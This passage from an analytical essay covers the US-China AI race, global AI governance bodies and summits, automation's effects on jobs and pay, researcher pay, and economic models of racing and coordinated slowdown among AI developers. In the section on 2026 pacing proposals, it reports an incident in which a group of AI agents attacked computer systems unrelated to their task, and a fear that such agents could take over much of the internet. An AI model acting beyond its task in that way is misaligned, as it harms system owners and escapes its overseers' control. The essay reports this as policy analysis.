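WAICO is the diplomatic part of the offer. Twenty-nine countries signed its founding agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026. The founders include 12 Asian and ten African countries, as well as Russia, Serbia, Cuba and Brazil (Stan, 2026, *World AI Cooperation Organization founded in Shanghai*). A council makes the decisions and a secretariat carries them out, according to SESEC's *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation*.

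China Economic Review's *China establishes AI governing body with 29 founding nations* (2026) reported that Xi also promised developing countries 5,000 training places over five years. If China divided them equally among the 28 other founders alone, each would get about 36 a year, enough to be useful to a small country's civil service but far too few to build an industry.

WAICO, the new body, is outside the United Nations system, although Beijing says it prefers the UN (Caixin Global, 2026). The UN secretary-general, António Guterres, still attended the signing and called WAICO a "natural development" of an initiative that Xi proposed in 2023.

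By late 2026 the United States had signed up most of the countries that make chips and chipmaking equipment to Pax Silica, while China's WAICO had more support among developing countries. Membership in either group doesn't show whose AI people use. Companies in a Pax Silica country may use Qwen, a Chinese model, and civil servants in a country that helped found WAICO may prefer ChatGPT.

### From Bletchley to New Delhi

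Four international summits have tried to bring both powers and everyone else together to discuss AI. The name changed from the AI *Safety* Summit at Bletchley Park in England to the AI *Action* Summit in Paris and the AI *Impact* Summit in New Delhi.

| Summit | Who endorsed the main text | On safety | On economic opportunity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley, November 2023 | 28 countries and the EU, including the United States and China | Warns of "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from frontier models | Mentions the benefits briefly |
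| Seoul, May 2024 | 27 countries and the EU endorsed the ministers' statement; China did not | Plans work on thresholds for severe risks | Puts innovation and inclusion beside safety |
| Paris, February 2025 | About 60 countries and organisations, including China; the United States and Britain refused | Says little about extreme risks | Stresses access, jobs and sustainable growth |
| New Delhi, February 2026 | 88 countries and organisations, including the United States, Britain and China | Makes secure and trusted AI one of seven themes | Stresses growth, skills and access to computing |

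The United States and Britain both refused to sign the Paris summit's declaration, but their complaints differed. Vice President JD Vance told the summit that nobody would win the future of AI by "hand-wringing about safety", and he warned other countries against partnerships with authoritarian governments. Britain said the declaration was too vague about global governance and did not deal properly with national security.

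Vance's speech is direct evidence that rivalry changed the American position, but rivalry explains the summits' wider change of emphasis less well. The United States had restricted chip sales to China a year before both countries signed the Bletchley declaration, so they were already rivals when they agreed to the strongest warning of the four summits. The change of emphasis began in Seoul, while Joe Biden was still president and eight months before DeepSeek released R1.

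The growing number of participants probably mattered more. A government with no frontier developer can't do much about a dangerous model in California, but it can ask for chips, training and a share of the growth. By the New Delhi summit, most participants were in that position. The hosts had their own interests too. President Macron used the Paris summit to advertise €109 billion of planned investment in French AI. France was also competing, though to attract data centres rather than to beat China.

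### The panel and dialogue at the United Nations

In August 2025 the UN General Assembly created a scientific panel on AI and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The panel's 40 experts are to summarise the evidence on AI every year without recommending policies. The assembly scheduled the dialogue for Geneva in July 2026 and New York in 2027. In February 2026 it approved the panel's members by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay voting against.

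Neither body can limit military AI, because the assembly restricted both to civilian uses. The panel could still help if disagreement about the danger is what keeps the United States and China racing. Scientists from both countries sit on it, and a shared estimate of the danger might reduce that disagreement. But the American government, which rejects global governance of AI, would have to take the panel seriously.

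### Whether strict rules drive investment away

Governments also compete through their laws. If companies move to wherever the rules are loosest, each government has a reason to relax its own, and all of them may end up with weaker rules than they wanted. The US government encourages looser rules. At the Pax Silica summit in June, 35 countries signed a statement on AI opportunity, and Helberg said governments should not view AI "primarily through the lens of restriction".

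Whether companies would move to avoid a law depends on what the law applies to. A company can avoid a tax on data centres by building them elsewhere. The EU's AI Act applies to AI sold or used in the EU, wherever the developer is based, so a company that moves its laboratory from Paris to Texas must still comply unless it also gives up its European customers. The Act's reach probably explains the American objections better than concern for Europe's economy does, since American companies would benefit if the Act mainly drove investment out of Europe.

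The Act could still hurt European companies. Compliance costs of $10 million would be 10% of revenue for a startup with $100 million in sales, but 0.1% for an American competitor with $10 billion. Strict rules can also delay products. In 2024 Meta withheld some models from the EU and blamed unpredictable regulation, though its main dispute was over data protection law, not the AI Act.

Investment figures give the claim little support. Stanford's AI Index put private AI investment in 2024 at $109.1 billion in the United States and $4.5 billion in Britain, or roughly $320 and $65 per person. Britain had left the EU and had no equivalent of the AI Act, so capital markets, energy prices and the presence of large technology companies must explain much of the gap. Europe might still have attracted somewhat more investment without the Act.

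The EU has nevertheless postponed part of the law. Its rules for high-risk uses, such as software that screens job applicants, were due to apply from August 2026. In November 2025 the Commission proposed a delay, and the new date is December 2027. For AI inside regulated products such as toys, the date moved from August 2027 to August 2028.

Officials said, correctly, that the technical standards companies needed to comply were not ready. The Commission was also under pressure from business and Washington. In July 2025 the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus and Mistral, asked for a two-year pause. The following month Trump threatened tariffs on countries whose digital rules he considered unfair to American companies.

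The EU's delay looks more like an attempt to speed up AI adoption at home than a concession in the race to build the best models. The postponed rules fall largely on European banks, employers and manufacturers that want to use AI. The EU did not postpone the duties of companies that make general-purpose models, which began in August 2025 and fall mainly on American developers. Those would have been the obvious rules to delay if fear of Washington had driven the decision. The delay also means that, for another 16 months, a job applicant rejected by a faulty program will have to rely on older laws.

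## How competition to automate affects jobs and pay

The European banks and employers that gained time from this delay compete to use AI, not to build it. An insurer with no competitors that could replace a third of its claims staff with cheaper software would probably do so, because it would keep the savings. AI would therefore cause those job losses even without a race. When other insurers can automate too, competition affects only how soon the jobs go, how many go, and who gets the savings.

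### What rivals change

Competition can push a firm to automate even if it would rather wait. If an insurer has costs of 95 for every 100 of sales and a competitor uses AI to cut prices by 10%, the insurer must cut its costs to 90 to match that price without making a loss. A firm may also automate simply because it expects this pressure. In February 2026 the payments company Block cut nearly half of its 10,000 staff, and its chief executive, Jack Dorsey, predicted that within a year "the majority of companies will reach the same conclusion". Managers who believe him have a reason to make cuts before their competitors do.

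Competition also moves jobs between firms. An insurer that automates early can undercut its competitors and win their customers. It may then need more staff than before, even though each policy takes less work, while the slower firms shrink. Anyone who surveyed only the firms that use AI would conclude that it creates jobs, because they would miss the losses at the slower firms.

Lower prices can also save jobs. Suppose AI cuts the labour needed for each sale by 20%. Employment holds steady if sales rise by 25%, since $0.8\times1.25=1$. A firm without rivals could keep its price, and its sales, unchanged. Competing firms have to pass much of the saving on to customers, and if a 10% price cut raises sales by 25%, employment stays the same. Few people would buy 25% more car insurance because it became 10% cheaper, but software sales might well rise that much.

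### Robots in French factories

*Competing with Robots* (Acemoglu, Lelarge and Restrepo, 2020) measured how jobs moved between firms in an earlier wave of automation. It followed 55,390 French manufacturers from 2010 to 2015. Only 598 bought industrial robots, but they tended to be larger and together employed a fifth of the sector's workers.

Hours worked grew about 11% more at the firms that bought robots than at similar firms that didn't. To see what happened to their competitors, Acemoglu and colleagues compared firms in the same main industry whose different product mixes exposed some to more robot-using rivals than others. When such rivals' market share was 10 percentage points higher, a firm's employment was 2.5% lower, though this estimate is rough and the data are consistent with anything from 0.4% to 4.6%.

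Combining the job gains at firms that adopt robots with the job losses at their rivals implies that a 20-percentage-point rise in adoption goes with a 3.2% fall in an industry's employment. In a conference version of the paper, Acemoglu and colleagues used a different calculation and put the fall at 1.6%. Neither figure includes jobs that cheaper goods may have created in other industries. Exporters that adopted robots did lower their prices.

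Firms that expect to grow are also more likely to buy robots, so the robots may not have caused all of the shift. Unlike most research on AI and jobs, the study measures how a competitor's automation affects a firm's own workers. It doesn't show whether firms automated because their rivals had. The shift may not last as long with AI, because small firms can subscribe to a chatbot far more easily than they can install a robot, and so can catch up sooner.

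### The argument that firms automate too much

In the French study, firms gained largely at other firms' expense. In *The AI Layoff Trap*, Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas (2026) argue that competing firms can automate until all of them lose, because the workers they replace are also customers.

Suppose three firms can each replace a worker who earns 100 with AI that costs 60, saving 40. Each worker spends 60 on the firms' products, 20 at each firm, and stops buying them after losing the job. If one firm automates, it saves 40 and loses 20 in sales, so it gains 20, while the other two lose 20 each. If all three automate, each saves 40 but loses 60 in sales, so each ends up 20 worse off.

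| This firm | No rival automates | One rival automates | Both rivals automate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps the worker | 0 | −20 | −40 |
| Automates the job | +20 | 0 | −20 |

In every column, a firm is 20 better off if it automates, so this is a prisoner's dilemma, and the firms stay in it even if they all understand it. A single owner of all three would keep the workers, because automating one firm would save 40 but cost the three firms 60 in total. Each firm counts only its own share of the damage, which is also how the hazard externality arises in the race to build AI.

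The full model has $N$ firms, and each chooses what fraction of its jobs to automate. Automating a job saves $s$ and destroys $\ell$ of spending. The easiest jobs go first, and the extra cost of fitting AI into the work rises steadily from zero for the first job to $k$ for the last. Each firm automates until the extra cost cancels its own gain, which gives

$$\alpha_{\text{rivals}}=\frac{s-\ell/N}{k},\qquad \alpha_{\text{joint}}=\frac{s-\ell}{k},$$

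where $\alpha_{\text{joint}}$ is the fraction that would maximise the firms' combined profit, and both are limited to between 0 and 1. The difference between them is

$$\frac{\ell}{k}\left(1-\frac1N\right),$$

so it grows with the number of firms. In one of Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas's examples, AI costs 30% of a wage, displaced workers recover 30% of their income, and workers spend half of what they earn on the industry's products. With very many competitors, firms then automate twice as many jobs as they would choose together.

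If AI also produces more per job than a person does, each firm has another reason to automate, because it hopes to take sales from its competitors. But since they all automate, no firm's share of sales grows. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas acknowledge that they measure results in money and that prices fall as output rises, so they do not conclude that better AI makes people poorer overall.

### Whether the spending really disappears

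The toy case assumes that displaced workers never earn again. If they recover a fraction $\eta$ of their income, the lost spending falls from 60 to $60(1-\eta)$. With $k=60$, the three firms would choose as follows:

| Share of lost income that workers recover | Jobs that competing firms automate | Jobs that would maximise joint profit |
|---|---|---|
| None | 33% | 0% |
| Half | 50% | 17% |
| All | 67% | 67% |
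| 120%, because the new jobs pay better | 73% | 87% |

If workers soon find equally good jobs, the problem disappears, and if they find better ones, competing firms automate too little. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas think workers usually recover less than they lost, and cite 1993 research finding that American workers who lost their jobs had large and lasting falls in earnings. Recent evidence supports this view. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Goldman says AI layoffs are starting to leave a 'long-lasting' scar*, reports that displaced workers take about five weeks longer to find a new job, and that those aged 35 and over suffer most. Five weeks' pay is only about a tenth of a year's pay, so the size of the loss depends mainly on what the next job pays.

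When AI replaces the worker who earned 100, 60 goes to the AI supplier and 40 to the firm's owners. Total sales at the three firms fall only if the supplier and owners spend less of that money on the firms' products than the worker did. Rich shareholders probably would, because they save more than workers do. It is less clear that AI suppliers would, since they are currently spending enormous sums on data centres, and so paying builders and engineers.

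Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas consider what happens when owners spend part of their profits. In the toy case, owners would have to spend 150% of the saving to replace what the worker spent. But this calculation leaves out the AI supplier's spending. The model also has no central bank, which could respond to a general shortage of demand by cutting interest rates.

Competition is also hard to blame because hardly any workers spend most of their wages on their own industry's products. Claims handlers, for example, spend theirs on things like food and rent. If all insurers merged into one company, it would lose almost no sales by dismissing them, so it would automate anyway. The lost spending would still hurt shops and landlords. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas say that a model with several industries would show a larger problem. That may be true, but rivalry between insurers would explain little of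 the problem in that model.

They suggest looking for profits that fall while layoffs rise, since a technology that cuts costs would normally raise profits. They grant that displacement has not yet reached the scale this would require.

### Young workers in exposed jobs

The most closely watched American evidence is *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026). It uses records from ADP, a company that runs payrolls for other firms, to track a fixed set of employers with 3.5 to 5 million staff in total from January 2021 to June 2026. It ranks occupations by how many of their tasks a language model could do.

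From November 2022, when ChatGPT was released, to June 2026, the number of 22- to 25-year-olds in occupations more exposed to AI fell by about 11%, while the number in less exposed occupations grew by about 10%. Young employment in the more exposed occupations was therefore 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the less exposed ones ($0.89/1.10\approx0.81$), compared with 15% lower a year earlier. Experienced workers showed no comparable gap, and total employment at the firms studied rose by 6%.

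Employers mostly hired fewer young people rather than dismissing those they already employed, and base pay did not adjust in the same way. Employment fell mainly in occupations where people use AI to do tasks for them, and was flat or rising where they use it to help with tasks. A general slump in office work would not obviously produce that pattern.

Other explanations remain possible. Fortune (2026) reports that critics have blamed interest rates, remote work and excessive hiring by technology companies during the pandemic. The gap persists when Brynjolfsson and colleagues exclude technology firms or account for interest rates, but it shrinks when they account for the education each occupation requires. Part of the gap also appeared before ChatGPT's release, and it is weaker in national surveys. Brynjolfsson and colleagues call their findings descriptive and do not claim that AI caused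 the gap.

Using the government's household survey, Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, found no significant rise in unemployment among recent graduates in the summer of 2026 compared with earlier summers, older graduates or young people without degrees. A broader rate that included graduates who wanted a job but were not looking for one was nearly two percentage points higher, but it had not risen significantly either.

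Both studies can be right, because a graduate who can't find work as a programmer and takes a job in a shop is missing from the exposed occupations but isn't unemployed. The household survey is also much smaller than the payroll data, so it could miss a modest effect.

Neither study isolates the effect of competition. Brynjolfsson and colleagues compare occupations, and a programmer's job is equally exposed to AI however many rivals the employer has. Some of their estimates compare different jobs within the same firm, which removes the effect of anything that affects the whole firm, including sales lost to a competitor that automated first. To find the effect of competition, researchers would need to compare similar firms whose rivals adopted AI at different times, as the French study did with robots.

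### Payrolls, layoffs and building sites

American employers cut 6,000 jobs in November 2026, when forecasters had expected a gain of 90,000 (CBS News, *U.S. labor market unexpectedly shed 6,000 jobs in November*, 2026). Unemployment still fell, to 4%, because 178,000 people left the labour force (Xinhua, *U.S. unexpectedly sheds jobs in November*, 2026). The job market had been recovering from a weak 2025, but revisions took another 78,000 jobs off the figures for September and October (AP, *US loses 6,000 jobs but unemployment falls*, 2026).

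Recent US job figures are weak evidence of AI's effect on employment. The monthly survey has a margin of error of more than 100,000 jobs, and CBS News pointed to high interest rates and inflation as possible causes of slow job growth. The economist Dean Baker told Xinhua that, with immigration close to zero, the recent average of 47,000 new jobs a month is enough to keep unemployment from rising.

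The investment bank Goldman Sachs tries to count AI's effect directly. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Goldman crunches the layoff math*, reports two of its figures:

- Companies attributed 208,000 layoffs to AI between May 2023 and October 2026, or about 5,000 a month. American employers lay off more than 1.5 million people in a typical month.
- By late 2026, construction employment linked to data centres was 319,000 jobs higher, relative to the general trend in construction, than in 2022. The figure published in June was 212,000.

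The difference between the two figures, 111,000, does not measure how many jobs AI has created. The layoff count includes only cuts that a company announced and blamed on AI, so it misses the jobs that firms never advertised, which is where Brynjolfsson and colleagues find most of the change. It may also include layoffs that had other causes, since investors are likely to prefer a company that says it is automating to one that says its sales are weak. The construction figure is an estimate, and the work ends when the buildings are finished.

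The construction jobs are the figure most clearly linked to the AI race, because rivalry affects how early companies build their data centres. The layoffs reflect a different competition among firms that use AI, and nobody has separated the cuts that rivals forced from those the firms would have made anyway.

Goldman's model put the net loss from AI at about 11,000 jobs a month in June, in a year when the economy has added an average of 71,000 a month. Employers blamed AI for a record 38,579 announced job cuts in May but only 1,265 in October. Yet *Employment Data Now Showing Signs of AI Taking Human Jobs* (Wilkins, 2026) describes an October memo in which Goldman saw effects spreading from technology to finance, telecommunications and administrative services.

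Goldman Sachs forecasts that AI could eventually displace one worker in 11, and finds that firms have historically saved such layoffs for downturns (Lichtenberg, 2026, *AI could displace one in 11 workers, Goldman says*). If that happens again, many firms will dismiss workers at the same time, when other jobs are scarce and customers are already spending less. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas's argument is most plausible under these conditions. For now, Goldman expects another year of little hiring or firing (Cameron, 2026, *AI Layoff Fears Linger Despite Data Center Revolt*).

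### China and India

In China, unemployment among people aged 16 to 24 who were not students reached 18.9% in August 2025, the highest since the statistics office changed its method in 2023. But more than 12 million students graduated that year during a long property slump, so the figure can't isolate any effect of AI.

*How Do Workers and Households Adjust to Robots?* (Giuntella, Lu and Wang, 2022) gives better evidence, from surveys that followed Chinese families over several years. Where workers were considerably more exposed to robots (by one standard deviation), employment fell by 7.5% and hourly earnings by 9%. Household consumption did not measurably fall, because families borrowed more. In *The AI Layoff Trap*, lost wages reduce sales at once, but this borrowing suggests that spending may not fall until years later, when families can't borrow any more.

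Automation in one country can remove jobs in another. Indian outsourcing companies, for example, sell the work of programmers and support staff to foreign clients. When an American bank gives this work to AI, it can let an Indian contract lapse without dismissing any of its own employees, so American employment figures don't include the lost jobs. The bank also has even less reason to worry that the Indian workers will spend less, since they were never its customers.

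The largest of these companies, Tata Consultancy Services, announced in July 2025 that it would cut about 2% of its staff. Its workforce fell from about 613,000 at the end of June to 593,000 at the end of September. The chief executive attributed the cuts to a mismatch of skills, not AI. He had an interest in saying so, because clients who believed AI was doing the work would ask for lower prices. One company's headcount is not enough evidence to separate the effect of AI from that of weak demand.

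### The contest for AI researchers

Competition has raised pay for the people who build AI. In 2025 Meta, which had fallen behind, tried to hire its rivals' best staff. Sam Altman said it had offered some OpenAI employees signing bonuses of $100 million. *The New York Times* reported that Meta offered Matt Deitke, a 24-year-old researcher, about $250 million over four years after he turned down half as much.

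Such sums make more sense in a race than in an ordinary market. Suppose a researcher's work is worth $10 million a year to whichever company employs them. If losing them to the closest rival would also cost their employer $15 million by reducing its chance of staying ahead, the employer should be willing to pay up to $25 million to keep them. The extra $15 million only keeps the researcher from working for someone else and buys no additional research.

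High pay may eventually draw more people into the field, but training them takes years. Until then, laboratories mostly recruit from each other, or from universities and government testing institutes that can't match their offers. Safety research can suffer even if no company cuts its safety budget, because the same people could work on either safety or capabilities.

Companies have also paid to hire whole teams from startups. In 2024, Microsoft paid Inflection about $650 million in a deal that let it hire most of the startup's staff. In 2025, Google paid $2.4 billion to license technology from the coding startup Windsurf and hire its leaders. Neither Microsoft nor Google took over the startup itself, so the deals could go through faster than normal acquisitions.

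Researchers who change jobs take knowledge with them, including which experiments failed. California does not enforce agreements that stop employees from joining a competitor, so companies there find it hard to protect a lead. Business Insider reported in 2025 that Google DeepMind had used such agreements in Britain to keep some departing staff away from rivals for up to a year. These agreements hold down pay and slow the spread of ideas, so they help whichever company is ahead.

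Governments, like companies, compete for AI researchers. The think tank MacroPolo counted authors at a leading AI conference in 2022 and found that 38% of the top researchers at American institutions came from China and 37% from the United States. A government that wants to lead in AI would presumably want to attract more such researchers, but in September 2025 President Trump imposed a $100,000 fee, initially for a year, on new H-1B visa applications for skilled workers abroad. The fee favours the richest employers, because a frontier developer that pays a researcher $1 million could absorb it easily, while for a university that pays $80,000 it is more than a year's salary.

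China introduced its K visa for young scientists and engineers the following month, which does not require a job offer. It also tries to keep the researchers it has. *The Wall Street Journal* reported in early 2025 that Chinese officials had told leading AI researchers and entrepreneurs to avoid visiting the United States. China may need foreign training less than it once did. A Hoover Institution study found that more than half of DeepSeek's researchers had never studied or worked abroad.

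### Protecting workers while competing with China

Whether a government protects most workers from automation depends on whether it can do so without falling behind in the AI race. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas recommend taxing each automated job by the amount that automating it harms other firms. In the toy case, a firm that automated a job would save 40 but pay 40 in tax and lose 20 in sales, so it would keep the worker.

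By their analysis, most other proposals would not change a firm's decision about whether to automate. A universal basic income gives people the same amount whether or not a firm automates. A tax on profits takes the same proportion either way, so the more profitable choice stays more profitable. Retraining helps because workers who find good jobs keep spending, and the automation tax could fund it. A voluntary agreement would fail because, as in a prisoner's dilemma, each firm would gain by breaking it.

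The tax has a weakness that Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas mention only briefly. If two of the three firms are in a country that taxes automation and the third is abroad, the foreign firm can automate, cut its prices and take the others' customers. The protected workers would lose their jobs to a foreign competitor instead of to AI. A charge on imports from countries without the tax could prevent this, much like the charges some governments propose for the carbon emissions of imports. But customs officers would have to work out how much of a foreign service a machine had performed. The problem is also limited to work that can cross borders, so it wouldn't arise between, for example, a hospital in Ohio and one in Shenzhen.

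How much job protections hinder a country in the AI race depends on whether its government is more afraid of falling behind in building the best models or in spreading AI through the economy. A rule requiring insurers to give a year's notice before replacing staff with AI would hardly slow Anthropic or OpenAI, though it might reduce their sales. It could slow the spread of AI through the economy, which Chinese policymakers seem to care about most. Someone who wants America to build the best models can therefore consistently support strong protection for office workers.

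The American plan of July 2025 offers training in AI, retraining for workers who lose their jobs and a research centre to study the effects, but it puts no limits on automation. In the model, this approach raises the share of lost income that workers recover but does not change each firm's incentive to automate. That is reasonable if few workers are displaced, but much less so if one worker in 11 needs a new occupation.

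Trump has sided with workers against automation when foreign companies would keep the savings. In December 2024, as president-elect, he backed dockworkers who wanted to keep automated machinery out of American ports, saying the savings were nowhere near worth the harm to the workers. Their 2025 contract bans fully automated terminals. Chinese ports are among the most automated in the world, so he was accepting a disadvantage in port automation while promising dominance in AI.

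China also protects some workers at its companies' expense. In December 2025, Beijing's labour authorities publicised the case of a man who had collected map data by hand since 2009, until his employer gave the work to AI and dismissed him. The company argued that the law let it end his contract because circumstances had changed so much. The arbitrators ruled that the company had chosen to adopt AI to stay competitive and could not make its employee bear the consequences. One case doesn't show how often Chinese employers obey the rule, but it weakens the claim that similar protections would put America at a disadvantage because China has none.

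Neglecting workers could also slow the race. In the American elections of November 2026, voters opposed development in 40 of 41 local ballot measures on data centres, according to J.P. Morgan figures cited by Cameron. Electricity and water were major complaints, but fear for jobs added to the opposition. Darrell West of the Brookings Institution told Xinhua that Democrats, who won control of Congress, are likely to propose job incentives and more training. If such measures made voters less hostile to data centres, they could help American developers more than they cost them.

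## What a joint slowdown would require

Voters who block a data centre may slow the company that wanted to build it, but its rivals can carry on. For a slowdown to last, it must bind the rivals too, which takes four things:

- a defined limit, so that everyone can tell a breach from ordinary work
- a way to detect breaches soon enough to respond
- trust that rivals will also stop
- coverage of every developer that could otherwise take the lead

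A cap on the computation used to train a model is a defined limit, unlike a promise to develop AI "responsibly". The number of laboratories the limit covers matters because, in Gan's model, one laboratory that slows down alone achieves only about a quarter of what a common rule would. Two papers by the economists Drew Fudenberg and Andrew Koh deal with detection and trust.

### When rivals can see each other stop

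In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh model two firms that develop AI at the same speed until each decides to stop for good. They assume that a firm's profit rises with its own technology and falls with its rival's. They also assume that danger comes only from pushing the most advanced technology further, and that a disaster ends both firms' profits. Once both firms have stopped, the danger is over and they keep earning.

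Suppose another month of development would raise a firm's profit by 5% if its rival stood still, and carries a 3% risk of disaster. The firm goes on. If the risk grows as the technology advances, it eventually reaches 5%, and going on no longer pays even against a rival that has stopped. Let $\pi(x,y)$ be the profit of a firm with technology $x$ whose rival has technology $y$, and let $\lambda(t)$ be the rate of disaster at technology $t$. The turning point is the first $t$ at which

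$$\left.\frac{\partial \ln \pi(x,t)}{\partial x}\right|_{x=t}\le\lambda(t).$$

If the firms see each other's decisions at once, neither goes past this point. A firm that stops there knows that its rival will notice and stop too, because the rival has nothing to gain from pulling ahead.

A race that ends can still be very dangerous. In one of Fudenberg and Koh's illustrations, both firms stop at the turning point, but the formula implies a 78% chance that a disaster has happened by then. If each firm got half the market regardless of its technology, they would stop when that chance was 22%. The firms ignore the harm to each other and to everyone else.

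### Slow detection and doubtful rivals

If a firm learns only after a delay that its rival has stopped, the rival loses ground in the meantime while the danger continues. If the delay is long enough, stopping achieves too little to be worthwhile. Each firm then races because the other does, and they can go on until disaster strikes.

In Fudenberg and Koh's numerical example, if we read their unit of time as a year, racing leads to disaster after one year on average. Yet endless racing sustains itself only if a stop takes more than 15 years on average to come to light. Racing is worth so little in this example that even a small chance of a timely response makes stopping attractive.

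Doubt about the rival is a bigger obstacle. Fudenberg and Koh next suppose that each firm may be a type that never stops. Sensible firms can then either stop together on an agreed date, or one can stop first and the other can follow when it notices. The table, calculated from their formulas, gives the lowest probability of a sensible rival at which each approach works.

| Average time to notice a stop | Both stop on an agreed date | One stops first |
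|---|---|---|
| 3 years | 8% | 24% |
| 1 year | 12% | 11% |
| 6 months | 18% | 8% |
| 1 month | 52% | 5% |

Faster detection makes stopping first safer, because a sensible rival follows sooner. But a firm also loses less by cheating on an agreed stopping date, since it can keep going until it has proof that its rival has stopped, and then stop too.

Faster detection can make stopping harder before it makes it easier. Suppose two firms each see a 9% chance that the other is sensible. If detection takes three years, they can stop together. If it takes one year, they can't stop together and neither can stop first, so every outcome is a race to disaster. If it takes six months, one firm can stop first.

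The required trust is low because the assumed danger is extreme. If detection takes six months, a firm would need 8% confidence to stop first when racing leads to disaster after 12 months on average, but 19% if the average were 20 months. Developers who think the danger is smaller would need more confidence.

### Three levels of risk

*Cooperating against Catastrophe* also allows for companies to slow down without stopping and to start again, as real companies can. In its model, safety knowledge advances at a steady speed $g$, measured as a fraction of the fastest speed at which firms can develop AI. Disaster is possible only while the leading firm's AI is ahead of safety knowledge. Firms can race at full speed or *pace*, which means advancing only as fast as safety knowledge does.

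At full speed, a firm's own progress raises its profit at rate $\alpha$ and its rival's lowers it at rate $\beta$. Two values of the danger then separate three regions:

$$(1-g)(\alpha-\beta)\qquad\text{and}\qquad(1-g)\alpha.$$

The first is what each firm gains if both race instead of pacing. The second is what one firm gains by racing if its rival's speed stays the same. If $g$ is one half, $\alpha$ is 20% a year and $\beta$ is 10% a year, the first is 5% a year and the second is 10% a year.

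- If the danger from racing is below 5% a year, the firms race, and lasting restraint is impossible without outside help.
- Between 5% and 10%, racing and pacing are both stable. Both firms would prefer to pace, as in a stag hunt, but neither gains by slowing down beside a rival that always races.
- Above 10%, pacing is stable and a permanent race is not, because a firm would gain by slowing down for a while even if its rival never did.

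With faster safety research ($g = 0.9$), the two values fall to 1% and 2%, so firms can sustain pacing at much lower levels of danger. In Gan's model, by contrast, laboratories speed up when safety research becomes more productive.

In the middle region, firms can sustain pacing by threatening to race if either breaks away. The threat is weaker when a firm can hide its best model until release. With the figures above and a discount rate of 15% a year, pacing holds even if a breakaway goes unnoticed for about a year when the danger is 5.5% a year, but for only about ten weeks when it is 5.1%. OpenAI released o3 almost four months after presenting it, and outsiders don't know how long the company had used it before presenting it.

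### Knowing what a rival has and what it is doing

In *Racing to the Precipice*, developers can become more reckless when they learn how capable their rivals are. Fudenberg and Koh's results don't contradict this, because the firms they model need to know whether a rival is still advancing, so that they can reward restraint or respond to a breach.

Rivals can use published test scores to judge how close they are to overtaking a company, but the scores are little help in judging whether it has slowed down. If a company's best score hasn't changed for three months, it may have stopped, or it may be training a much stronger model in private. An inspector could confirm that the company had kept to an agreed pace without publishing its methods or scores. That would give rivals some reassurance without revealing how close they were to overtaking it.

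### The proposals of 2026

On 28 July, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, asking the American government to support an international effort to develop tools that could "deliberately pace" automated AI development. By September, 1,386 people had signed. They asked for the means to slow down rather than an immediate slowdown, which makes sense if nobody can yet check whether a rival has complied.

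In September, Anthropic's chief executive wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors. He also cited an incident in which a group of OpenAI's agents attacked computer systems unrelated to their task. He feared that a similar group could take over much of the internet within six to 12 months. He argued that an extra year or two would let researchers study models that are now capable enough to misbehave in informative ways.

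He proposed three steps. First, each frontier developer would give outside evaluators the kind of access employees have. Second, companies in democracies would agree on safety standards and limits on speed. Third, governments would seek an agreement with authoritarian states. Anthropic immediately committed to the first step. Sam Altman, Demis Hassabis and Elon Musk expressed support.

Two weeks later the White House chose something milder. On 29 September President Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with leaders of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes its four layers of checks:

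1. Internal controls monitor each model's abilities and alignment during training and use, and should keep it from hacking other systems.
2. An internal team checks that the controls work.
3. An independent outside auditor checks them too.
4. An independent committee of the board receives the reports and makes sure the company fixes any problems.

The accord is voluntary, with no penalties and no limit on the speed of AI development. Trump called it morally binding and said AI companies should police themselves. Basu (2026) summed up the terms in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The audits might still catch dangerous mistakes, and the signatories left open the possibility of turning the four layers into law.

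At the end of November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlined legislation that would make a company wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. The law would also require risk assessments, outside testing and evaluators inside companies, and let the government block risky training. Amodei opposes a general pause. *AI* (Parekh, 2026) reports that Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait of its own and postponed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks.

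| Proposal | Limit on speed | Who would check | Who is covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employees' letter | None, but tools that could support one | Not settled | Several countries, if they join |
| White House Accord | None | Company staff, outside auditors and boards | Six American companies |
| Amodei's proposed law | A wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days | Evaluators inside companies, and the government | Frontier developers under American law |
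| Anthropic's own measures | A 14-day wait and one delay of at least six weeks | Evaluators inside Anthropic | Anthropic |

The effect of a fixed wait depends on how fast companies are moving. Suppose a developer produces a much stronger model every 120 days and needs each model to begin work on the next. A 60-day wait would lengthen the cycle to 180 days, and a 14-day wait would lengthen it to 134. If AI shortened the cycle to 30 days, the 60-day wait would triple it to 90 days. The rule would therefore slow development most when AI was improving itself fastest, which is when Amodei thinks time is most valuable. In practice, the slowdown would be smaller because developers could keep using older models during the wait.

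The weak point is the definition of "much stronger". Companies already release models more often, with smaller improvements, and a developer could avoid the wait by keeping each improvement just below the threshold. A rule that counted the total improvement since the last wait would prevent this, but regulators would need a measure of capability that companies could not easily manipulate.

### Capture, China and concentrated power

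Axios reported that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", meaning that an industry shapes rules to suit itself. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, had raised a related objection, though he agrees that commercial racing is dangerous and wants regulation. He points out that Amodei's company was winning the race and preparing to sell shares, and he doesn't think the industry should be trusted to police itself.

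Both are right to be suspicious, since expensive audits would burden a new company more than Anthropic, and a freeze would preserve the current ranking. A waiting period would less clearly favor the leader, because followers could use the time to catch up if it applied only to models beyond the present frontier. Lawmakers could also reduce the risk of regulatory capture by exempting small developers and keeping companies from choosing their own inspectors.

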